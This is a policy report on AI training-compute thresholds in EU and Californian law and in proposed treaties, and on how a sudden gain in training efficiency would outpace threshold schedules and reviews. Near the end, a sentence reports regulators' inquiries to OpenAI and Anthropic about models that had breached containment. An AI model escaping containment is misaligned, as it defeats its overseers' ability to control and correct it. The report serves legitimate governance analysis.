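# Emergency revision of AI compute thresholds after a sudden gain in training efficiency

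## Training-compute thresholds and why efficiency gains weaken them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies to the training of an AI model. The European Union and California have written such thresholds into law, and researchers have proposed much stricter ones for an international agreement. Compute serves as a proxy for how capable, and so how dangerous, the finished model will be, which is harder to measure. This proxy works only while a given capability requires roughly the same amount of computation, but developers find better training methods every year, so capabilities that once required a training run above the threshold can later be reached below it. Legislators can plan for gradual gains in efficiency. A sudden gain is harder to plan for because it can bring a capability below the threshold before any scheduled change takes effect.

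### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a basic calculation such as a multiplication. Training compute is a total, not a speed, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, about a thousand such chips would take a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

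For language models there is a shortcut. A model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, then training compute C is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. About two are needed for the model to make its prediction, and about four for the training program to work out how to correct the model. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) gives an example in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

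The shortcut assumes that a model uses every parameter on every token. Many recent models consist of specialised parts and send each token through only a few of them, a design known as mixture of experts. Training compute counts only the operations that the chips perform, so for these models P is the number of parameters active on each token. A model that uses 10 billion of its 100 billion parameters on each token and trains on 10 trillion tokens has a training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of what the shortcut would give if P included all its parameters.

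A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method and allows a 30% margin of error. That margin hardly matters when the thresholds in use are a factor of ten apart, and what is counted matters more. The Commission counts fine-tuning (further training on selected material after the main run) and the generation of private synthetic data. It excludes exploratory research that leads to more efficient techniques, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a developer distils a smaller one by training it on the parent's outputs. The compute used to find a better method is therefore not included in the total for the model that benefits from it.

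Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the large initial run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute used and developers repeat it many times. That argument is weaker now. According to *AI software progress*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up the later stages of training on a smaller model.

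### Duties and bans on one scale

Existing laws use compute thresholds to trigger duties. Heim and Koessler describe this as an initial filter that uses a simple measurement to identify the few models that deserve attention, before closer evaluation determines what safeguards they need. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the main downside is unnecessary paperwork and testing, and the EU AI Act lets the developer argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

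A compute cap forbids training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. The best-known proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Its draft agreement would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. A cap has no second check behind it, so if it is set too high, a legal run can produce a dangerous model.

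| Training compute | Where the line appears | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's proposed agreement | Inspectors monitor the run |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's proposed agreement | The agreement forbids the run |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The law presumes systemic risk; the developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | The developer must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents; large companies must also publish and follow a safety framework |

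The European Commission's *General FAQ* also gives a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a mark of a general-purpose model. Such models carry lighter duties than those that meet the 10^25 FLOP presumption in Article 51 of the EU AI Act. California's SB 53 (2025) counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) toward its 10^26 FLOP threshold.

None of these thresholds is near the present frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the largest training runs at probably more than 10^26 FLOP. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOP, arguing that it would burden smaller developers. He put the leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. MIRI's cap of 10^24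 is a thousand times lower. A training run of that size costs around a million dollars by MIRI's estimate, and the cap would have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI doesn't think current models are dangerous in the relevant sense, but it chose a low cap because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take.

### Why regulators count compute

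Regulators care about capability, but it is difficult to regulate directly because a developer can test a model's capabilities only after training it. By then, MIRI argues, containing the model may be impossible. Companies can calculate training compute before a run starts, using the intended model size and amount of data, and they plan large runs carefully because of the expense.

Outsiders can also check training compute. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model's design or training data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that AI chips are physical objects and that a small number of companies dominate several steps of their production. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, which makes them much harder to control. California's SB 53 reflects part of this reasoning.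 It requires state officials considering a new definition of a frontier model to take into account how early a developer could tell that the definition applies and whether other parties could verify it. Any proposed replacement for compute will have trouble meeting those two criteria.

Compute thresholds are weak because compute is only indirectly connected to risk. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise, and Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, still call compute a very crude proxy for risk. In 2024 they also expected the relationship between compute and risk to shift gradually, and an emergency procedure is a precaution in case it breaks abruptly instead.

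### How the same capability comes to need less compute

Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), describes efficiency using a curve that shows capability rising with training compute. A better method shifts the curve to the left, so that the same capability needs less compute, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. With a tenfold gain, a run of 10^24 FLOP does what used to take 10^25. A model that would have fallen under the European presumption then falls outside it, even though it is just as capable.

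Some of the gain comes from algorithms in the strict sense. The standard example is language modelling's switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. Better data may account for more of the gain. Developers now filter their training text heavily and use existing models to write new text aimed at the skills they want. Distillation can also save a lot of compute. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model, which kept 97% of the capability of the model it learned from and took only 3% of the compute. But someone must train the larger model first, so distillation helps followers reach a known capability with less compute and does much less to produce new capabilities.

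Heim and Koessler report that improvements made after pretraining can also help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Ho lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering, had a roughly tenfold gain of this kind on some science and mathematics tests. Developers can apply such improvements to existing models, including those whose training compute was well below the threshold. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest that regulators could set a threshold at about a tenth of the level they would otherwise choose.

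### Estimates of the average rate

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports published estimates of training-efficiency gains ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. At the low end, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, just enough to reach a threshold set at that level, would take about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, compared with about 1.7 × 10^23 at the high end. A regulator would face very different problems in the two cases, but the low and high estimates measure different things.

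The figure of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. It covers only pretraining, for models from 2012 to 2023, and implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

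The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Aaron Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included the effects of later training. For each of a series of score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, he identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through those models over time. The median slope was 16 times a year. An average weighted by his own judgement of the levels was 57, which he rounds up to 60.

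The individual slopes ranged from about 2 to about 30,000, which a critic in the comments took as a sign that the method was unreliable. He also suspected that the result depended on two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44 instead of 57, with the median unchanged at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections still stand, including that newer models may owe part of their scores to tuning for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which isn't counted as training compute. Scher expected about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

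Scher measures catch-up progress, his term for how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once someone has reached it. This seems the right measure for a threshold meant to catch a known capability. For a cap meant to prevent capabilities that no one has yet reached, it probably overstates how quickly the required compute falls, since followers can learn from a stronger model that a pioneer doesn't have.

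*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a middle estimate of how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, using a capability score that combines many tests. Ho summarizes its main result as a sixfold reduction per year, and reports about tenfold from a more direct reading of the same kind of data. His own best guess for all stages of training together is also tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Companies seldom disclose their training compute, and one critique suggests that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than his 2024 method implies.

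An efficiency gain may also differ in size between small and large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and found that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage exceeds 20,000 times, though the exact figure is unreliable because the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. They attribute most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, both of which bring larger gains as runs grow. If the pattern holds, some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from the growth of training runs, and a cap that stopped that growth would also slow efficiency gains. A rate measured on frontier models could then be too high for runs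 near 10^22 or 10^24 FLOP.

### Schedules, reviews and breakthroughs

One of the two ordinary ways to keep a threshold current is a fixed decline schedule, which sets out in advance how the number will fall. For example, a cap of 10^24 FLOP that drops by a factor of three each year stands at about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years. Everyone knows about each reduction in advance, and nobody has to win an argument for it each time. But the schedule works only if it assumes the right rate. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, then after two years about 4 × 10^21 FLOP can train a model that would originally have taken 10^24, and that is below even the level at which MIRI would start monitoring.

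In a periodic review, officials reconsider the threshold at set intervals. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess the evidence every year, starting by January 2027, and to recommend changes to the legislature. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act sets no timetable, but requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary and lists algorithmic improvements among the reasons. A review can also raise a threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that models above it may turn out to be safer than feared as understanding improves, and that cheaper compute brings more small companies into its scope. For a cap on training compute, however, efficiency gains create pressure only to lower the threshold. Barnett writes that it must come down once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it.

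Schedules and reviews both assume some rate of efficiency improvement. An efficiency breakthrough is an advance that cuts the compute needed for a given capability well beyond that expected trend. With estimates of the trend this far apart, whether a gain counts as a breakthrough depends heavily on the baseline chosen. A tenfold gain equals about two years of progress at 3 times a year, but less than seven months at 60 times a year. A regulator who hasn't settled on an expected rate beforehand will have to argue about the baseline while also arguing about whether a breakthrough has occurred.

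## What a sudden efficiency gain does to a fixed schedule and to a periodic review

Once a regulator has settled on an expected rate of progress, it can work out the effect of a breakthrough mostly by arithmetic. Suppose a compute cap forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and that training a dangerous model takes exactly that much compute on the day the cap comes into force. Ordinary progress divides the required compute by three each year, which is near the low end of published estimates. In month 6, a developer publishes a method that divides it by ten overnight. Nobody could set a real cap so precisely, but the simplification shows how much of the problem comes from the breakthrough and how much from slow rule-making.

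From month 6 onward, the compute that a dangerous model requires in month t is

10^25 ÷ (10 × 3^(t/12)) FLOP

The gap is the cap divided by the compute a dangerous model requires. That required compute has drifted down to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP just before the breakthrough, and falls to 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP just after it.

### A schedule that declines at the right rate

A fixed decline schedule that matches ordinary progress perfectly lowers the cap smoothly by a factor of three each year. The cap equals the compute a dangerous model requires until month 6, and from then on it is ten times too high. In month 18, the cap is 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP and a dangerous model requires 1.9 × 10^23. Both fall at the same rate, so the gap stays tenfold for as long as ordinary progress continues. A cap that falls in one step each year does worse, because the gap grows from tenfold just after each step to thirtyfold just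 before the next.

All this assumes that the breakthrough came on top of ordinary progress. It may instead have brought forward some savings that researchers would have found piece by piece over the following years. When efficiency triples each year, a tenfold gain takes log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years. If the breakthrough only brought those 2.1 years of progress forward, the required compute stays at 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP while the cap keeps falling. The gap narrows to a factor of 3.3 a year after the breakthrough and closes in about month 31.

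Whether an emergency revision is necessary depends largely on whether the shift is permanent or temporary. If it is permanent, no later step in the schedule will close the gap, so waiting only delays intervention. If it is temporary, the schedule will become correct again without intervention, and the case for intervening depends on whether two years of exposure are tolerable. Intervening in this case also carries a risk, because a regulator who cuts the cap tenfold and leaves the schedule running will have a cap ten times too low by month 31.

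Two years of exposure might be tolerable for a rule that only requires notification and testing. It probably isn't for a cap, because a single dangerous model could cause the harm the cap is meant to prevent. Barnett argues that one state could not verify that another had deleted every copy of such a model, since ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips, and that a model which takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a handful. Officials can raise a cap that turns out to be too low, but they may be unable to undo a training run that a high cap allowed.

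### Whether the shift is permanent

The best-studied breakthrough is language modelling's move to the transformer after 2017. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the threefold annual rate, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 46), which they equate to nearly two years of progress. If the transformer had only brought later gains forward, progress should have slowed for a couple of years afterwards. They compared the rate of progress before and after cutoff years from 2016 to 2020. With the cutoff at 2018, they found no clear slowdown, and if anything the rate rose slightly. That points towards a permanent shift, although they warn that the test has little statistical power.

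*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives some reason to expect the opposite. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements, interrupted by rare changes of architecture. Apart from the transformer and the rebalancing of model size and data, the improvements they count amount to only a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They also found that gains overlap: a set of improvements whose separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold yielded only 7.9-fold when combined. A large new gain may therefore partly replace smaller ones that would otherwise have followed.

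If they are right, past breakthroughs make up most of the threefold yearly average, and a schedule that follows the average already allows for the next one. The slower progress is between breakthroughs, the sooner the schedule catches up after one. Taking the transformer out of Ho and colleagues' figures lowers the average only from about 3 to about 2.4 times a year, and at that pace the schedule would need about eleven years to make up a tenfold gain. Spreading Gundlach and colleagues' 2.6-fold gain over the whole period gives about 1.09 times a year, and the schedule would catch up in 2.3 years. The 2.3-year estimate is probably too optimistic, because their count leaves out most improvements in data and everything since 2023.

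The gap could also grow if the breakthrough speeds up later research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises this possibility because improving algorithms is intellectual work that AI may automate relatively early. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this feedback by estimating how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the number is above one, progress accelerates, provided that AI also becomes able to do new research tasks quickly enough. The central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and the acceleration sustains itself in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency in this model means research output per unit of compute used to run AI systems, and a method that reduces the compute needed to train a model need not reduce the compute needed to run it.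 But if ordinary progress did rise from threefold to sixfold a year after the breakthrough, the gap under the schedule would reach a factor of twenty after one year and forty after two.

In month 6 nobody can tell whether the shift is permanent or temporary, and waiting a year doesn't help much. By month 18 the required compute is 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP if the shift was permanent and 5.8 × 10^23 if it was temporary. This factor of three is well within the disagreement among current estimates of ordinary progress. So it seems sensible to set a cap as if the shift were permanent and raise it later if progress stalls.

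### Waiting for the annual review

Now suppose there is no schedule and officials review the cap once a year. The cap stays at 10^25 FLOP between reviews, so ordinary progress widens the gap. By the review in month 12, the cap is 30 times too high, because the breakthrough contributes a factor of 10 and ordinary progress a factor of 3. If officials then take six months to decide, the cap is 52 times too high by the time the new one takes effect. With an out-of-cycle review that ends in a decision in month 9, the cap is 23 times too high when it is replaced.

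| Month | Compute a dangerous model requires (FLOP) | Gap with a smooth schedule | Gap with an annual review, decided in month 18 | Gap with an out-of-cycle review, decided in month 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6, after the breakthrough | 5.8 × 10^23 | 10 | 17 | 17 |
| 9 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 10 | 23 | 23, then 1 |
| 12 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10 | 30 | 1.3 |
| 18 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 10 | 52, then 1 | 2.3 |

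The drop to 1 in the last two columns assumes that officials set the new cap at the compute a dangerous model will require on the day the cap takes effect. If they start the annual review in month 12 and adopt that month's figure, then when the cap takes effect in month 18 it will be 1.7 times the compute a dangerous model requires.

Ordinary progress accounts for a factor of 5.2 in the 52-fold gap, and the breakthrough accounts for the other factor of ten. A schedule running between reviews would have dealt with the ordinary progress but not the breakthrough. That is still a good argument for having both a schedule and periodic reviews.

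In this example, holding reviews more often may not bring the new cap forward at all. If reviews are every six months, a breakthrough just after the month 6 review waits until month 12, and with a six-month decision the new cap still arrives in month 18. Keeping the annual review but deciding within one month would bring the cap forward to month 13.

That result depends on the date of the breakthrough. If a breakthrough is equally likely at any time, the average delay before a new cap takes effect is the decision time plus half the interval between reviews. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating. If the decision takes six months, reviews every two months produce an average delay of seven months, the same as annual reviews with a one-month decision.

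| How often officials review | Time to decide | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Every 3 months | 6 months | 7.5 months | 9 months |
| Every 2 months | 6 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Every 12 months | 1 month | 7 months | 13 months |

Frequent reviews have a shorter maximum delay, so someone mainly worried about bad timing would prefer them. But however frequent the reviews are, the delay can't be shorter than the time it takes to decide. An out-of-cycle review removes the wait for the next scheduled review, leaving only the time needed to notice the breakthrough and decide, which totals three months in the example.

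Even three months may be too long. At the rated speed Heim and Koessler give for the A100, a thousand of these chips perform 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP in about three weeks. A developer with the new method and a modest cluster could therefore legally finish training a dangerous model while officials were still considering the evidence. The duration of the gap matters more here than its size, because a gap of 23 and a gap of 52 both leave the cap well above what a dangerous model requires.

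### Who benefits from the new method

The gap shows how much room a breakthrough leaves under the cap, but not who will use it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance because it costs less. The performance effect is that every developer, including those already ahead, can get more performance from a given budget. Their model works in dollars, so it also counts cheaper chips, but a better training method alone can produce both effects.

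The access effect can be very large. They report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In the worked example, the breakthrough also cuts the cost of training sharply, but in a day. Heim and Koessler priced a run of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million in 2024, counting only chip rental. At the same prices, 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $400,000.

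The performance effect means that large developers usually keep their lead. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor in compute, a mid-sized company and an individual, who each gain a new capability once methods are good enough for their budget. The large investor gets it first, then the company, then the individual, and by then the large investor has moved on. They infer that dangerous capabilities will tend to appear first at a few large developers and spread afterwards. Governments can use the time in between to test the capability and prepare defences.

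A sudden breakthrough shortens the time governments have to prepare. If training efficiency triples every year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches each capability about 2.1 years after the leader. When a tenfold gain becomes public, that developer can immediately train a model as capable as the leader's best from the day before. The leader can use the method too and remains 2.1 years ahead, but governments lose the time they were counting on to prepare for the capabilities the leader had reached over the past two years.

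If the leader keeps the method to itself, its effective advantage grows from tenfold to a hundredfold, a lead of about 4.2 years, and the spread to others stops for a while. Pilz and colleagues think secrecy is increasingly common. OpenAI published the architecture and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods still spread through leaks, employees who change companies, and independent discovery.

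Large developers may gain more than small ones even from a method that everyone has, if its benefit grows with the size of the training run, as the transformer's seems to have done. The main estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assume no such growth, but Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with the most compute. This advantage might not last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because their runs were growing. Under a lasting limit on compute, they might instead learn to make better use of small runs.

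Pilz and colleagues note that when performance approaches a ceiling, the leaders stop pulling away and others catch up. A compute cap has a similar effect because it stops the leaders from using more compute on a run than anyone else. Developers that can afford 10^25 FLOP then differ only in skill and secret methods. In month 18 of the example, each of them can legally train a model that would have taken 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, if the gains hold at that scale. The first dangerous model could then come from any of them, not necessarily from one of the few companies that governments watch most closely.

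### Whether to lower the threshold or raise it

Heim and Koessler think a breakthrough gives regulators a reason to lower the threshold, as the example has assumed so far, but also a reason to raise it. The threshold has to fall to keep covering models with the same capabilities. But better methods also put those capabilities within reach of startups and academics, and a rule that covers them all becomes burdensome for them and expensive to supervise.

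A better training method doesn't make 10^25 FLOP any cheaper, so if the threshold stays there, the method alone brings no small developers into scope, and it lets some capable models out. The burden on small developers appears mainly when regulators lower the threshold to keep covering models of the same capability. Lowering it to 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP would extend the rule from runs that cost millions of dollars to runs that cost a few hundred thousand, which many more organisations can afford. The burden is therefore mainly an objection to lowering the threshold that far, and it becomes a reason to raise the threshold only if chips also get cheaper.

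Heim and Koessler also treat efficiency gains as an upper limit on how quickly a threshold might have to fall. A model's danger depends on more than its capability. If AI helps defenders more than attackers, or if institutions get better at handling attacks and failures, a model that was dangerous in month 0 may be less dangerous by month 18. The right threshold would then fall less than 52-fold, or could even rise. Such changes are plausible over several years, but an overnight breakthrough leaves society no time to adapt, so the right reduction in an emergency is probably close to the upper limit.

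Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different views of the rule's purpose, which may be to catch every model above a fixed level of danger or to catch whichever models are currently the most advanced. Suppose that in month 0 the largest training run uses 10^26 FLOP. A regulator who wants to cover the most advanced models sets the threshold at a tenth of that, or 10^25 FLOP, and a regulator concerned with a fixed level of danger happens to choose the same number. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. By month 12, the first regulator's threshold should have risen to 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the second's should have fallen to 3.3 × 10^23, a 150-fold difference.

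If all the leaders adopt the breakthrough, it hardly affects the threshold that follows them, because they still have the largest runs and the most advanced models. If an outsider instead uses the new method to match the leaders with a tenth of their compute, its model belongs to the group that the rule is meant to catch but sits at or just below the threshold. A lower threshold then makes sense until the leaders have trained new models with the same method and moved ahead again. An emergency revision to this kind of rule may therefore only need to be temporary, even when the efficiency gain is permanent.

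A threshold could also adjust automatically with the size of the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, compare this approach with fixed thresholds. Extrapolating from models released between 2017 and 2023, they forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. In their median forecast, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would address the concern about burden by keeping the number of regulated models manageable. But the size of the largest run to date can never decrease, so a threshold tied to it would never fall in response to a breakthrough, however dangerous the models below it became.

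Laws don't always make clear which purpose a threshold serves. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines how legal rules that rely on proxies such as compute thresholds can fail to serve their purposes. A regulator can correct such a failure only if it knows what the purpose was. The EU AI Act associates systemic risk with models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler take to mean the most advanced at any given time. On their reading, the 10^25 FLOP threshold should move with the most advanced models, and a breakthrough that the leading developers quickly adopt gives the Commission little reason to lower it. Article 51(3) names algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the threshold but doesn't specify whether the Commission should raise or lower it in response.

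## How quickly existing laws and treaty proposals could change a threshold

The worked example assumed that officials could replace a cap three months after a breakthrough. In practice, that depends on who may change the number and how long a decision takes to become binding. This section compares the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, an American executive order revoked in January 2025, and several proposals for international limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the full text of MIRI's proposed agreement, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the same revision rules more briefly. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a much shorter treaty with the same cap of 10^24 FLOP. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*,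 proposed a "pause button" for large training runs, made up of chip controls, tracking and legal limits.

Only MIRI's draft gives anyone an explicit emergency power over the number itself, and no government has adopted it.

| Instrument | Who can change the number | What starts the process | Shortest time to legal effect | Emergency route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: the 10^25 FLOP threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Commission's judgement that a change is necessary | Expert consultation plus three months; less if Parliament and the Council both waive the wait | None |
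| EU AI Act: single models | Nobody; the Commission designates the model and the number stays | The Commission's own initiative or an alert from the scientific panel | No fixed minimum | Designation can serve as one |
| California's SB 53 | The state legislature | A bill, with or without a recommendation from the yearly assessment | On signature, if two-thirds of each house agree; otherwise normally the next 1 January | None in SB 53 itself |
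| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | The Secretary of Commerce | The secretary's judgement | No fixed minimum | No separate one |
| MIRI's agreement | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | A proposal from the body's head | The same day | Yes, for 30 days |
| Miotti's treaty | A conference of the parties; later perhaps an agency | A conference at least once a year | Not specified | None for the number |
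| Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal | Regulators, with an expert panel | Regular panel meetings and capability tests | Not specified | Not specified |

### The European Commission and the 10^25 FLOP threshold

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which amends details of a law without the full legislative process. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite this power as an example of how regulators could revise thresholds quickly. A delegated act is quicker than a new law, but it normally takes months.

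The European Commission's text of *Article 97* requires the Commission to consult experts from every member state before adopting the act. After adopting it, the Commission notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, and each has three months to object. Either can extend the period by another three months, and an objection from either blocks the act. The act can take effect sooner only if both tell the Commission that they won't object. The Commission must follow the same procedure to add benchmarks to the compute threshold instead of changing the number.

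A 2016 agreement between the three institutions, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2015)216* (2016), contains further rules that mostly add time. National experts must receive the draft early enough to prepare, and they get another chance to respond if the Commission changes the draft's content. The three-month objection period begins only when Parliament and the Council have the act in every official language. The Commission doesn't send them ordinary delegated acts between 22 December and 6 January, or between 15 July and 20 August. If an act is ready on 15 July, more than five weeks pass before the objection period can start.

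The 2016 agreement also describes an urgency procedure, which lets a delegated act take effect immediately. The Commission must repeal the act if Parliament or the Council objects. But the Commission can use this procedure only where the underlying law provides for it, and Article 97 doesn't. This is a little surprising, because the agreement mentions security and safety matters as suitable cases and includes a standard clause for legislators to copy. Legislators amended Article 97 in 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the consolidated text of 27 July still has no urgency procedure. Adding one would take another amendment to the Act, so legislators would need to do it well before a breakthrough.

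For now, the early waiver is the only way to shorten the wait. No rule sets a minimum wait, so a new threshold could take effect within days of its adoption if Parliament and the Council were both alarmed enough. But both have to respond, so if either has doubts, it can do nothing and let the three months run.

The Commission may also take longer to decide on a change than Parliament and the Council take to consider it. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states that September on plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their companies. An internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis,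 2026). But in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, even though tens of models looked likely to cross the threshold within months. The consolidated text of July 2026, a year after the first report, still gives 10^25 FLOP.

A sudden breakthrough would be more alarming than a slowly growing list of regulated models, so the Commission might well move faster. But it would be proposing a lower threshold to governments that had recently asked for a higher one, and they could object through the Council.

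### Designating a single model below the threshold

The Commission can deal with a single model more quickly. In the European Commission's text of the Act, Article 51 also treats a model below 10^25 FLOP as presenting systemic risk if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities. *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets this condition or the developer knows that it will. So a developer that used a new method to train a highly capable model with 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP might already have to notify. But it would have to judge this from its own tests, and with no numerical threshold to apply, it could plausibly decide that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

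If the developer doesn't come forward, the Commission can designate the model as presenting systemic risk, which brings the same duties as crossing the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts. The European Commission's text of *Article 90* lets the panel send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must include a contact at the developer, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

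*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the timetable for alerts. A simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, then has two weeks to process it. If the AI Office asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until that information arrives, so the process can take longer than two weeks. The AI Office must also inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states are represented, before taking any measures.

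The two-week limit applies to deciding whether to use the AI Office's powers, such as demanding documents or evaluating the model. The rules set no deadline or minimum wait for designation. After designation, the developer must wait six months before asking the Commission to reassess the model, and must then offer new reasons. Parliament and the Council also have at most six months to consider a delegated act. If the Commission designated a model at about the time it adopted a lower threshold, the model would therefore remain under the stricter rules until the new threshold took effect.

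Designation works best when one company has the new method and keeps it secret. If the method is public and dozens of developers use it, the AI Office has to find each model and justify designating it separately. Designation also tends to come only after training, which may be acceptable for the duties the EU imposes on developers but would be little use for enforcing a cap.

The alert system is also new. The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026, and the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October and then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI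 and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. The panel can therefore meet outside its regular cycle and contribute to an investigation within weeks. At its regular meeting on 23 November, it was still defining its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons risks and loss of control. Training efficiency wasn't on that list, though members can propose topics.

### California's yearly assessment and the revoked federal order

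Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the threshold, which it does in yearly assessments, the first due by 1 January 2027. The legislature has to pass a new law to change the threshold. Under California's constitution, an ordinary law normally takes effect on the 1 January after its passage. An urgency law takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

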